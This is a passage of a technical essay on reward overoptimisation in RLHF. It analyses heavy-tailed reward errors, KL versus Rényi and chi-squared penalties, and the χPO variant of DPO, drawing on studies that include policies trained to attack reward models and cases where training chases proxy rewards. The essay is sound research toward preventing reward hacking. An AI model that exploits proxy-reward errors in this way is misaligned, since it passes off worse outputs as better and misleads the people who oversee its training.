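This argument holds only if Z is finite at every β, which is a stronger condition than a light tail. If the error has an exponential tail, e^(−x), the average of exp(X/β) is finite only when β is above 1, and otherwise there is again no best policy. The tail has to fall faster than every exponential, as a normal tail does.

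Kwa and colleagues state a similar result as their Theorem 4, but their printed proof is circular. They split the policy's outputs at the median proxy reward and bound the average utility from below by two terms, one of which is half the average utility. They then assume this term becomes infinite in the limit, which is what the theorem is supposed to prove. They also leave independence out of the printed statement, although they list it as an assumption in the discussion.

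### Selecting outputs with a high reward

The failure also occurs without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues consider an optimiser that draws outputs at random from the reference and keeps only those whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold t. An output with utility v passes if its error is above t − v, so selection raises average utility only to the extent that a higher v makes passing more likely.

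With the Pareto error and a threshold of 1,000, an output with a utility of 3 is only 0.9% more likely to pass than one with a utility of 0. As the threshold rises, this advantage disappears and the average utility of the outputs that pass returns to the reference's level. With a standard normal error and a threshold of 10, the output with a utility of 3 is about 170 billion times more likely to pass. As the threshold rises, average utility grows without limit, provided that V has no maximum. An exponential error again falls in between. The output with a utility of 3 is e³, or about 20, times more likely to pass at any high threshold, so selection raises average utility by a fixed amount and raising the threshold further doesn't help.

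These results assume that X and V are independent and that the tails have some regularity. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, separately proved that the tail of the gap between goal and measure determines whether Goodhart's law applies. Kwa and colleagues also ran a simulation that took the highest-scoring of up to 65,536 random draws, with utility varying twice as much as the error in most cases. Utility kept rising with the number of draws when errors were normal, but when they were lognormal or Student-t, it rose and then fell, with the decline usually starting between 100 and 1,000 draws.

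### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Nobody can observe the error directly, so Kwa and colleagues measured the reward. If the reward is light-tailed, the error probably is too, because a heavy-tailed error would make the reward heavy-tailed unless an equally heavy tail in utility cancelled it.

They generated 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens and scored them with two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and one called Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 responses of up to 133 tokens from Llama 2 7B-chat. The Pythia scores and Starling's scores for the Llama responses looked roughly normally distributed.

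Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to interpret. They included one outlier, and their upper tail was thicker than a normal distribution's. The Hill estimator uses the largest values in a sample and settles at a constant if the tail is a power law. For these scores, it was near 0.20 among the highest values but fluctuated when lower ones were included. A steady value of 0.20 would indicate a tail like t⁻⁵. Kwa and colleagues gave more weight to the Llama responses because a language model is a more realistic reference than random tokens.

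Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for high-scoring sequences with Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a method that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the reward. The best sequence scored 2.2377, compared with an average of 0.3329 for the Llama responses, and its log-probability under Llama was −1,339.70. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise copied Llama would have a KL of

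0.01 × (1,339.70 + log 0.01) ≈ 13.35 nats

and would gain 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), or about 0.019, in average reward. Kwa and colleagues print a gain of 0.02571, which doesn't match their formula. Adding the two rewards instead of subtracting them gives 0.02571, so there may be a sign error in one of the printed numbers. The gain is tiny in either case. With 13.35 nats, a policy could instead produce only the best one in 630,000 of Llama's responses, which for a normally distributed reward would raise the average by about five standard deviations.

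*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) later found a similar result for Skywork-Reward-V2, a newer reward model. It examined the model's scores for 5,000 samples from each of two partial solutions to a competition mathematics problem. The bulk of each distribution was irregular, but the upper tail was close to a truncated normal. Training on human comparisons may explain this. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 10 already means that people prefer the higher-scoring response by about 22,000 to 1, so the comparisons provide little training signal for larger gaps.

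Estimates of tail shape are easy to get wrong, though. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, studied toxicity scores for text from four language models. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to make the tail much heavier, raising the estimated tail index by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. All four models' scores also looked heavy-tailed at first, but only because toxicity scores can't exceed 1 and many were close to that limit. After a transformation that removed the limit, the tails looked light. Zhou points out that Kwa and colleagues didn't check whether their estimates were stable across thresholds.

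Even a stable estimate describes only the part of the tail that was sampled. If one response in a million received an extremely high score, a sample of 16,000 responses would miss it 98% of the time.

### Would training find these policies?

Catastrophic Goodhart proves that these policies exist, but training has to find them by trial and error. In the Pareto example, the reference produces a reward above 10,000 once in a trillion responses, so a training run that starts from the reference won't find one by chance. If it did, the reward would stand out in the training records, and engineers could investigate. That safeguard would be weaker if a model could work out which outputs score highly without trying them in training.

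Kwa and colleagues think KL and reward are more likely to grow together during training than KL is to shrink to zero, which leaves room for utility to improve. They expect trouble in two situations. In the first, an engineer puts the average reward through a function that levels off, such as a sigmoid, before subtracting the penalty. Once the average reward is very high, the objective can improve only by reducing the KL, which brings utility back to the reference's level. In the second, an engineer fixes the KL at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did in some experiments. Better responses and rare extreme rewards then draw on the same KL budget, and the extreme rewards may offer more proxy reward per nat.

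A rare sequence that is unlike anything around it offers no gradual path to a heavy tail, but training does exploit the tail when such a path exists. Kwa and colleagues trained Pythia 1B with a KL target of 0.5 and added an artificial heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than normal. Later its responses were full of the word, and the proxy reward passed a billion.

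Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a more systematic test in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and a KL penalty, using a small reward model as the proxy and a stronger one as the gold standard. To make the tail heavier, they raised the absolute value of each proxy reward to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and kept its sign, which leaves the ranking of responses unchanged. With these rewards, the gold score rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference, while the proxy reward generally kept climbing. Part of the collapse may have come from a penalty that was too weak for the new scale, because they kept the penalty coefficient at 1 while the high powers enlarged every reward above 1.

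Another experiment used a policy trained to attack an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model with token sequences that need not make sense as text. Under a KL penalty, the policy's rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. A reward model's scores can therefore look light-tailed on ordinary text even when an optimiser can find sequences that score extremely high. This differs slightly from the situation in the theorem, which is about how often the reference policy produces extreme rewards.

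### Bounding the reward

No real reward model has a truly heavy tail. A model with a finite vocabulary and a length limit can produce only finitely many responses, so one of them has the highest reward and Z is finite. If all rewards lie within a range of width B, the inequality that limits the rise in V also gives a limit for the proxy:

rise in U ≤ B√(K/2)

At a KL divergence of 0.003 nats, the average reward can rise by no more than 0.4 if the reward has a range of 10, but the limit is about 390,000 if the range is ten million, which is too high to offer any protection in practice. Kwa and colleagues therefore treat a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range.

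The simplest remedy is to keep the reward within a narrow range, either by clipping it or by passing it through a function that levels off. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reports tests of both in PPO training. Lowering the ceiling on the reward reduced reward hacking. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also reduced it, lowering the proxy reward but improving the win rate. Functions that rose steeply from the starting reward and then levelled off gradually worked well, but one that rose slowly at first and levelled off abruptly still led to reward hacking late in training.

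Clipping removes useful information when extreme rewards are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits are heavy-tailed. If an engineer clips its reward, the agent is penalised no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one. Clipping does little harm in other settings, such as Atari games, where researchers routinely clip score changes to between −1 and 1. Clipping also gives an excellent response and an overrated one the same reward when both reach the ceiling. The ceiling limits how much the policy gains from a single error, but the policy can still make that error more often.

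### Overoptimisation without heavy tails

The best-known evidence of overoptimisation doesn't seem to involve heavy tails. Gao and colleagues measured it in 2022 and found that the gold score under reinforcement learning followed d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL and a and b are fitted constants. Past its peak, this formula falls without limit. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the gold score held up for longer. A policy five times larger peaked at almost the same KL.

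Nearly all of these reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty, so the curves show the effect of the reward errors themselves. The proxy score eventually grew roughly in proportion to d, as the bound σ√(2K) permits for a normally distributed reward. A heavy-tailed reward could have grown much faster. But if the errors were light-tailed and independent of utility, the gold score should have kept rising. Gao and colleagues made the same point about independent normal noise and concluded that there was another cause. They suspected that optimised responses were moving outside the range of the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

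Kwa and colleagues also attribute the conflict to dependence between error and utility, though they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones they tested. An example in their paper shows how easily dependence can break the light-tailed result. Utility, V, is standard normal. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise, so the proxy is right on average at every level of utility. Yet nearly all outputs with a very high proxy reward come from the middle band, because large errors are much more common than equally large utilities. The paper gives the limit of average utility as 0, but it should be 1, because a higher V within the band still makes a high total more likely. With either limit, average utility eventually stops improving as optimisation increases.

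Dependence can also make utility fall. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) studies questions with right and wrong answers, where the reward model's scores are normally distributed within each group. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers' scores vary more, picking the highest-scoring answer helps at first and then hurts as more answers are sampled, because the most extreme scores belong to wrong answers.

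A KL penalty has the same problem. Suppose that the reference is right half the time, right answers score 2 points higher on average, and the standard deviation is 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones. The formula for the best policy gives these results:

| β | Share of answers that are right |
|---|---|
| very large | 50% |
| 0.625 | 83% |
| 0.3125 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.4% |

Every score in this example comes from a normal distribution, and Z is finite at every β. The penalty works as intended and β has a good setting, but a setting about three times smaller ruins the policy.

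Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out what happens when V and X are jointly normal and correlated. As the threshold on the proxy rises, average utility changes in proportion to it, with a slope of

(Var V + Cov) / (Var V + Var X + 2 Cov)

where Cov is the covariance of V and X. They assume that utility varies more than the error, which guarantees a positive slope, and conclude that dependence doesn't change the outcome in the light-tailed case. Without that assumption it can. If V has a variance of 1, X has a variance of 4 and their covariance is −1.5, utility falls by a quarter of a unit for each unit of proxy reward. They also give a heavy-tailed example in which large errors tend to accompany low utility. Average utility then falls to its minimum, which is worse than the return to the reference's level that Kwa and colleagues derive for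 independent errors.

Recent experiments have reproduced the peak under other conditions. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The highest gold score that selection could reach grew roughly as the square root of the log of the number of comparisons, as their theory predicts. The pattern was the same when they replaced selection with an approximation of the best policy under a KL penalty, computed by reweighting 8,192 sampled responses per prompt. For the smallest reward model, they couldn't tell from the data whether the score grew this way or in proportion to the log itself.

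Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, replaced the numerical reward with a language model that picks the better of two stories, so there were no extreme scores to exploit. They used this judge's choices to train a 4-billion-parameter writing model with online DPO, and a larger judge rated the results. When the training judge reasoned before answering, the writing model's rating still peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. Judges that reasoned were more accurate on a fixed test set, but in seven of eight comparisons the writing model reached a higher peak with a judge that answered directly.

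## Do penalties stronger than KL hold under heavy tails?

Reverse KL fails under heavy tails because it depends on the density ratio only through its logarithm, so a policy can make very rare outcomes enormously more likely with only a small increase in the penalty. A divergence that grows faster with the ratio can prevent this. How much faster it has to grow depends on the tail of the reward.

### The moment condition

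Write r for the density ratio and E₀ for an average under the reference. The policy's average reward is E₀[rU], because weighting by r turns an average under the reference into an average under the policy. Hölder's inequality bounds the average of a product by measuring each factor separately:

E_π[U] ≤ (E₀[r^α])^(1/α) × (E₀[|U|^q])^(1/q), where q = α/(α − 1)

The first factor equals exp[(α − 1)D_α/α], so it depends only on the Rényi divergence of order α. The second depends only on the average of |U|^q under the reference, which is called the reward's moment of order q. If that moment is finite, a limit on the Rényi divergence also limits the average proxy reward.

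At order 2, q is also 2, so the reward needs a finite variance. Applying the inequality to r − 1 and to the reward minus its mean gives a simpler form, where σ is the reward's standard deviation under the reference:

rise in U ≤ σ√χ²

As the order goes to infinity, q falls to 1, so a cap on the density ratio needs only a finite mean. As the order falls towards 1, q grows without limit.

| Limit on | What the reward needs under the reference | Power tails that qualify |
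|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (order 1) | a finite average of exp(aU) for some a > 0 | none |
| Rényi, order 1.5 | a finite third moment | thinner than t⁻³ |
| Rényi, order 2, or chi-squared | a finite variance | thinner than t⁻² |
| Rényi, order 3 | a finite moment of order 1.5 | thinner than t^(−1.5) |
| Largest density ratio (order ∞) | a finite mean | thinner than t⁻¹ |

All moments of the lognormal distribution are finite, so a limit on the Rényi divergence of any order above 1 works for a lognormal reward, even though a limit on KL fails.

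The Pareto reward discussed earlier exceeds t with probability t⁻³. Moving 0.001 of the probability above 10,000 produces a chi-squared divergence of about 10⁶ and a KL divergence of 0.020 nats. Moving 0.0001 above a million produces a chi-squared divergence of about 10¹⁰ and a KL divergence of 0.003 nats. The more extreme move therefore has a smaller KL divergence, but its chi-squared divergence is ten thousand times larger. The standard deviation of this reward is 0.87, so no policy with a chi-squared divergence of 1 can raise the average by more than 0.87.

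A chi-squared penalty also fails when the probability of a reward above t is t^(−1.5), which gives the reward a mean of 3 but an infinite variance. Suppose a policy raises that probability to 10/t for some large t. The mean reward rises by about 30, while the chi-squared divergence is about 100/√t, which is 0.1 when t is a million and 0.001 when t is ten billion. With a larger constant than 10 and a large enough t, a policy can reach any mean reward within any chi-squared limit. A divergence of order above 3 would prevent this.

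Tightening the limit doesn't help when the moment is infinite. Some policy at a finite divergence then has an infinite average reward, and the optimiser can follow it a small fraction w of the time and copy the reference otherwise. Mixing the two this way multiplies the chi-squared divergence by w² and leaves the average reward infinite. *What's in a ball?* (Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer, 2015) proves a general version of this for risk management, where an analyst asks how large expected losses could be if the true model lies within some divergence of the fitted one. Under mild conditions, a small limit allows the same kinds of tail as a large one.

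*Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (Birghila, Aigner and Engelke, 2021) gives a formula for the highest probability of an extreme value under a limit on divergence from the reference. For the t⁻³ reward, the reference exceeds 10,000 once in a trillion samples. A KL limit of 0.1 allows a policy to exceed it about once in 210 samples, and a chi-squared limit of 0.1 about once in three million. Under a chi-squared limit, a policy can halve the exponent of any power tail. A t⁻³ tail can therefore become as heavy as t^(−1.5), which still has a finite mean, but a t^(−1.5) tail can become as heavy as t^(−0.75), which has an infinite mean.

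Statisticians make the same trade-off when they bound a model's error on new data. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) gives a bound that uses chi-squared in place of KL. This bound needs only a finite variance, but it converges more slowly.

Real rewards have a maximum, so all their moments are finite, and what matters in practice is how large they are. If an engineer clips the t^(−1.5) reward at a million, its standard deviation is about 63, and a chi-squared limit of 0.1 allows the average reward to rise by up to 20. The t⁻³ reward has a standard deviation below 0.9 whatever the maximum.

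### The best policy under a stronger penalty

With a chi-squared penalty, the optimiser maximises E_π[U] − βχ². Setting the derivative equal to a multiplier λ, as for KL, gives

U(x) − 2β(r − 1) = λ

r = 1 + (U(x) − λ)/(2β), or 0 where this is negative

The density ratio now rises in a straight line with the reward, whereas under KL it rises exponentially. Zhang and colleagues derive the best policy under a limit on the Rényi divergence of any order above 1. Its density ratio is proportional to

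max(U(x) − τ, 0)^(1/(α − 1))

where the limit determines the threshold τ. At order 2 this is the straight line again. At order 11 it is a tenth root, so an outcome that clears the threshold by 1,000 is only twice as favoured as one that clears it by 1. At very high orders the ratio is nearly the same for every outcome above the threshold, as it is for a quantilizer, which samples from the reference's top-scoring outcomes.

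The power function limits the influence of extremely high rewards because it grows much more slowly than an exponential. Zhang and colleagues credit the truncation with this, but the truncation removes outcomes below τ.

In the example with outcomes A, B and C, suppose that the reference produces C one time in a million and that C's reward is 20. With β at 1, reverse KL gave C 99.8% of the probability. A chi-squared penalty gives C about 0.001%, A 85.5% and B 14.5%. (C gets about 0.002% if the divergence includes the factor of one half that some papers use.) For the policy to produce C half the time under the chi-squared penalty, C's reward would have to be about a million, compared with about 14 under reverse KL. This protects the policy well if C's reward is an error, but it also means the policy almost never produces C even if C really is that good.

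### A Rényi limit is safer than a Rényi penalty

Limiting chi-squared is the same as limiting the Rényi divergence of order 2, because D₂ = log(1 + χ²). As penalties with a fixed β, the two behave very differently, because the logarithm makes the Rényi penalty much smaller for large departures.

If a policy produces only rewards above t, in the same proportions as the reference, its Rényi divergence from the reference is log [1/T(t)] at every order, where T(t) is the reference's probability of exceeding t. The policy's average reward is above t, but if the tail is heavy, the divergence is eventually smaller than any fixed positive multiple of t. The penalised objective E_π[U] − βD_α therefore has no maximum, whatever the order α and however large β is. When T(t) = t⁻³ and t = 10,000, the average reward is 15,000 and the divergence is 27.6 nats, so even at β = 100 the penalty is less than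 a fifth of the gain in reward.

A penalty on chi-squared itself doesn't have this weakness. The reward rises by at most σ√χ², so the objective exceeds its value at the reference by at most σ²/(4β).

Policies that defeat a KL penalty can be almost indistinguishable from the reference. Even the weaker, logarithmic penalty improves on this. When the moment condition holds, a policy with a runaway reward must have a large Rényi divergence from the reference, so an engineer who tracks that divergence accurately would see the policy moving away.

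### Penalties only slightly stronger than KL

A chi-squared penalty can be far stricter than a heavy tail requires. Suppose the reward exceeds t with probability e^(−√t), which is heavy-tailed but much thinner than a power law. Moving 0.001 of the total probability to rewards above 10,000 raises the mean by about 10. The resulting distribution has a KL divergence from the original of 0.09 nats, but a chi-squared divergence of about 3 × 10³⁷.

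Kruse and colleagues designed divergences for this intermediate range. When the policy has a much heavier tail than the reference, log r at an extreme reward is close to the log of one over the reference's density there. For the tail e^(−√t), that is about √t, so (log r)² is about t. Averaging (log r)² under the policy is then much like averaging the reward, so limiting one limits the other. The corresponding f is r(log r)², which has only one more factor of log r than KL's r log r. The move in the example has a divergence of about 8.7 under this f.

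Zhang and colleagues reach nearly the same function by a different route. They work with *sub-Weibull* rewards, for which the probability that |U| exceeds t is at most 2 exp[−(t/K)^θ], where K is the scale and θ is the tail parameter. A normal distribution has θ = 2, an exponential has θ = 1, and values below 1 allow heavy tails. Power laws and the lognormal have tails too heavy to be sub-Weibull for any θ.

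One of their examples shows why KL is inadequate here. Take n candidates whose scores are independent noise with the tail e^(−√t). A selector picks the top score with probability 1/log n and otherwise picks at random. The *mutual information* between the scores and the choice is the KL divergence between their joint distribution and the one they would have if they were independent. It stays below 1 nat however large n is. But the chosen score exceeds the average score by about 15 when n is a million and by about 29 when n is a trillion. This selection bias grows without limit as n increases. The order-2 Rényi version of the mutual information also rises, from 8.6 nats when n is a million to 21 nats when n is a trillion.

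Their main result for training, Theorem 5.2, starts from an inequality that holds for any density ratio r and any non-negative y:

r y ≤ 2^(1/θ) r [log(r + A)]^(1/θ) + exp(y^θ)

where A is a constant that depends on θ. Set y to the distance of the reward from its mean, divided by K, and average under the reference. The left side becomes the policy's average distance from that mean, in units of K. The last term averages at most 2, by a suitable choice of K. The middle term is a divergence, and a Rényi divergence of any order above 1 bounds it. The result is

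rise in U ≤ K (2^(1/θ) [D_α + c]^(1/θ) + 2)

with another constant c that depends on α and θ.

Hölder's inequality guarantees a finite limit for these rewards, since all their moments are finite. The theorem's bound grows more slowly, as a power of the divergence rather than exponentially. But its constants are large. For θ = ½ and order 2, c is about 9.1, so the bound on the rise is 335K even when the policy is identical to the reference. For the e^(−√t) reward, σ√χ² is the tighter bound until the Rényi divergence reaches roughly 15 nats.

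A similar guarantee covers *best-of-n* sampling, which draws n responses from the reference and returns the one with the highest reward. No response is more than n times as likely as under the reference, so the Rényi divergence from the reference is at most log n at every order. Zhang and colleagues use this to show that the proxy reward grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ).

### What happens to true utility

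All these bounds limit how far the proxy reward can rise. Zhang and colleagues describe their theorem as preventing catastrophic Goodhart "in the reward model". That qualification is needed because a policy can satisfy the bound while true utility stays flat or falls.

For a chi-squared penalty strong enough that it cuts no outcome off entirely, the effect on utility is easy to calculate. The density ratio is then 1 plus the reward's distance from its mean, divided by 2β. Averaging U and V with those weights gives

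rise in U = Var U/(2β)

rise in V = (Var V + Cov)/(2β)

where Cov is the covariance of V and the error X. Only variances and covariances matter, so the shape of the tail makes no difference as long as the variance is finite.

Suppose V is standard normal and X is an independent error with the t⁻³ tail. When β is about 2.1, the chi-squared divergence is 0.1, the proxy rises by 0.42 and utility rises by 0.24. The penalty cuts off about one outcome in ten thousand, which hardly affects the result. Chi-squared has an advantage over KL here because the same reward has no best policy under a KL penalty.

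Whether the penalty prevents overoptimisation depends on β, however. If β falls to 0.000025, overoptimisation returns even though every bound still holds. The policy then produces only outputs with proxy rewards above about 100. Their average proxy reward is about 300, nearly all of it error, and utility is only 0.02 above the reference's level.

Whether a stronger penalty holds also depends on how error and utility are related. The ratio of the two rises equals the slope Majka and El-Mhamdi found for jointly normal V and X, so utility still falls if their covariance is negative and larger in size than the variance of V. A stronger penalty reduces the damage only by reducing optimisation.

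A lighter error tail can even lead to lower utility. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's heavy-tailed example, utility is exponentially distributed with mean 1, and the largest errors occur where utility is lowest. Outputs with a proxy reward above 100 have an average utility of about 0.001 if the error has a tail of t^(−1.5), and about 0.000001 if the tail is t⁻³. By the moment condition, a chi-squared limit can handle only the t⁻³ error.

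### Training with Rényi penalties

In Zhang and colleagues' GRPO experiment, the gold score collapsed under KL once a power transformation had made the proxy reward heavy-tailed. They also ran the experiment at every Rényi order from 2 to 10. The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B, the proxy reward model had 0.5 billion parameters and the gold one had 1.7 billion. Each run lasted up to 1,500 steps, and they evaluated it on 128 held-out prompts every ten steps.

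At these higher orders, the gold score typically rose and then levelled off, and it kept increasing with the proxy reward over the range the runs covered. Higher orders also avoided the decline in a test with a policy trained to attack a reward model.

These results are encouraging, but β was 1 in every run. Rényi divergence never falls as its order rises, so at the same β a higher order penalises any given policy at least as heavily, and sometimes far more. In the t⁻³ example, the policy that moves 0.001 of its probability above 10,000 would be penalised 0.02 at order 1 and 13.8 at order 2. A stricter penalty could produce a plateau by stopping the policy before the gold score starts to fall. To test whether the higher order itself helps, one would have to raise β for KL until its runs reached the same proxy reward as the order-2 runs, and then compare gold scores. Zhang and colleagues report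 no such comparison.

The experiment also uses a penalty, whereas Theorem 5.2 gives a guarantee only for a given amount of divergence. For a reward with a truly heavy tail, the penalised training objective has no maximum at any order. The plateaus are therefore evidence about what training does over 1,500 steps, but they don't confirm the theorem.

High-order divergences are also hard to estimate. At order 10, the estimate averages the ninth power of the density ratio over samples from the policy, so a response whose log ratio is 2 nats higher than another's counts about 66 million times as much. Training used four responses per prompt, and the reported divergences come from 16 prompts, so the largest sampled ratio probably dominates them.

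There is also some doubt about the KL baseline, because Zhang and colleagues don't name their estimator. Zhang and Ba point out that the k3 estimator has the gradient of forward KL. That penalty does little to discourage outputs the reference rarely produces, so if the run that collapsed used k3, a true reverse KL penalty might have done better.

As a check, they replaced the power transformation with random Weibull noise added to the reward, and the gold score again rose and levelled off. That sweep covered orders 2 to 10 and had no KL run. The noise averaged zero for every response, so the policy couldn't raise its expected reward by favouring overrated responses. The check is therefore evidence that training stays stable when rewards are noisy, but it doesn't test what happens when a reward model consistently overrates certain responses.

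### Choosing an order

An engineer who knew the tail could pick the lowest order that satisfies the moment condition, and so avoid a stronger penalty than necessary. In practice the tail must be estimated, and Zhou's results on toxicity scores suggest that these estimates can change substantially with the sample size. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes a diagnostic based on the reward's tail for best-of-n selection, but presents it as a pre-deployment audit that still requires independent checks against the truth.

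Yano and colleagues describe a 2026 method, Best-of-Tails, that selects optimistically when the reward is light-tailed and applies a pessimistic penalty when it is heavy-tailed. The penalty uses the Tsallis divergence, which is the Rényi divergence on a different scale.

By Yano and colleagues' own analysis, a heavy tail is not always a warning sign. On questions with right and wrong answers, a reward can be heavy-tailed because right answers sometimes get extreme scores. Best-of-n selection then keeps improving as n grows, and a penalty chosen from the overall tail would suppress right answers. The shape of the reward distribution doesn't show whether the extreme scores belong to right or wrong answers, so someone has to check a sample of the highest-scoring outputs.

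## Does a chi-squared penalty protect against errors in a learned reward?

A chi-squared penalty protects against a reward that is accurate on average over the reference's outputs but wrong about some of the rarer ones. KL gives much weaker protection against the same errors. The errors in this section are bounded, so they have no heavy tails. They arise because the reward model was trained on too few examples, or because the proxy only correlates with what people want.

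### From error on the data to error under the policy

Let X be the error in the reward, r the density ratio, and δ the root-mean-square error under the reference, √E₀[X²]. Training a reward model on the reference's outputs keeps δ small. The average size of the error under the policy is E₀[r|X|], and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality (Hölder's inequality at order 2) gives

E_π|X| ≤ √E₀[r²] × √E₀[X²] = δ√(1 + χ²)

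Huang and colleagues use a version of this inequality for rewards learned from comparisons, which reveal only the differences between rewards.

Suppose the reward overrates a one-in-a-million response by 1 unit and scores every other response correctly, so δ is 0.001. A policy that gives this response half the time has an average error of 0.5. Its chi-squared divergence is about 250,000, so the bound is also 0.5. Its KL divergence is only 6.2 nats, between the targets of 6 and 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues set for GPT-2.

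The difference between the two divergences grows as the reward becomes more accurate. The next table shows how often a policy can give the overrated response under each limit.

| Probability under the reference | Chi-squared limit of 1 | KL limit of 1 nat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.3% | 22% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

Making the error a thousand times rarer reduces the worst case by a factor of more than 30 under the chi-squared limit, but by little more than 2 under the KL limit.

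### Competing with the policies that the data cover

The inequality leads to a guarantee about true utility. Write C for the coverage of a policy, 1 + χ². Let π̂ be the policy that maximises E_π[U] − βχ², and let π* be any other policy that we would like to match. The proxy overrates π̂ by at most δ√Ĉ and underrates π* by at most δ√C*, where Ĉ and C* are their coverages. Since π̂ also does at least as well as π* on the penalised objective, its shortfall in true utility is at most

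δ√C* + β(C* − 1) + [δ√Ĉ − β(Ĉ − 1)]

Only the bracket depends on the learned policy. Because √Ĉ grows more slowly than Ĉ, the bracket never exceeds β + δ²/(4β), whatever policy the optimiser finds. This gives

shortfall ≤ δ√C* + βC* + δ²/(4β)

The term βC* is the loss from restricting the policy when π* is good, and δ²/(4β) is the loss from favouring outcomes that the learned reward overrates. Setting β to δ/(2√C*) makes the two terms equal, and the shortfall is then at most 2δ√C*.

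This is a guarantee under *single-policy coverage*, meaning that the amount of data needed to match a policy depends only on how well the data cover that policy. Without the penalty, δ√Ĉ remains in the bound, and Ĉ could be as large as the coverage coefficient of the worst-covered policy the optimiser might choose. The guarantee then requires *all-policy coverage*, meaning that the data cover every policy the optimiser might choose.

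δ² is typically inversely proportional to the number of examples, so the data needed for a given shortfall grow in proportion to C*. A policy that always gives a response of reference probability p has a coverage coefficient of 1/p. Matching that policy takes 500 times as much data when p is one in a thousand as when p is a half. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) points out that a reference can give every response some probability and still provide poor statistical coverage.

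A chi-squared penalty is thus a form of pessimism, but one that doesn't need a separate measure of how uncertain each reward is.

### A one-line change to DPO

Huang and colleagues built this penalty into DPO and called the result χPO. DPO's implied reward is β log z plus a constant, where z is the density ratio. χPO replaces log z with z + log z and clips the differences between these implied rewards. The rest of the training is the same.

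The new expression comes from a penalty that adds KL to half the chi-squared divergence:

f(z) = ½(z − 1)² + z log z

For a suitable f-divergence, the reward that a policy implies is β f′(z) plus a constant, and here f′(z) is z + log z. Chi-squared alone isn't suitable because its best policy can give some responses zero probability, and we can't tell from a zero how low the response's reward was. The KL term keeps every probability positive. The guarantee is the same with z + γ log z for any γ above 0 and up to 1. Wu and colleagues list forward KL, reverse KL and the mixture among the suitable divergences, but plain chi-squared and total variation are not suitable.

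The mixture also limits the density ratio z. The ratios average 1 under the reference, so some response has a ratio of at most 1, and its z + log z is at most 1. If rewards lie within a range R, z + log z differs by at most R/β between responses, so it is at most 1 + R/β for the highest-rated response. The ratio for the highest-rated response is therefore also at most 1 + R/β. The same argument for KL, with log z in place of z + log z, gives a limit of exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 11 for the mixture and about 22,000 for KL. Both penalties allow the policy to reduce a response's probability by a factor of up to exp(R/β), so the mixture is stricter than KL mainly about increases.

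### Following a wrong reward to an unseen response

The four-response problem on which DPO+SFT fails also shows how χPO differs from DPO. On its second prompt, the reference policy almost always gives either a0, which is worth ½, or a3, which is worth 0. If the rare responses a1 and a2 are both missing from the n comparisons, training may produce a false reward that gives a2 a value of 1 instead of 0.

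With n = 1,000 and the false reward, the two penalties give these policies:

| β | Share of a2, KL | True reward, KL | Share of a2, χPO | True reward, χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.1% | 0.457 | 0.2% | 0.395 |
| 0.1 | 12.8% | 0.433 | 0.3% | 0.478 |
| 0.05 | 95.7% | 0.022 | 0.5% | 0.497 |
| 0.02 | almost 100% | 0.000 | 1.2% | 0.494 |
| 0.005 | almost 100% | 0.000 | 4.9% | 0.476 |

Always giving a0 would earn 0.5. χPO stays within 0.03 of that for every β from 0.005 to 0.1, although it is trained on the same wrong reward. At β = 0.2 it does worse than KL, because the stronger penalty keeps it from moving far enough towards a0.

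On this prompt alone, a well-tuned KL penalty is adequate and scores about 0.47 at β = 0.15. KL fails at every β only when the problem also includes the other prompt, where such a strong penalty hurts performance.

The example also reproduces a puzzling effect of DPO, which often lowers the probability of both preferred and rejected responses. At β = 0.05, the KL policy reduces a0 from 50% to about 4% and almost eliminates a3. These are the only two responses that were compared, and the probability they lose goes to a response outside the data.

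### What the theorem assumes

The theorem for χPO has the same form as the bound above. With a well-chosen β, the shortfall relative to any policy π* is at most proportional to √(C*/n), with factors that depend on the range of rewards and the number of candidate policies. Choosing that β requires knowing C*, and without it the bound grows in proportion to C* instead of √C*.

The theorem assumes that the compared responses come from the reference, that labellers choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, and that the network can represent the best policy under the mixed penalty. It also assumes a limit on the rewards that the candidate policies imply. The factor for the range of true rewards is e^(2R), or about 22,000 when R is 5. Huang and colleagues regard this factor as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model, where comparisons give little information about large gaps in reward.

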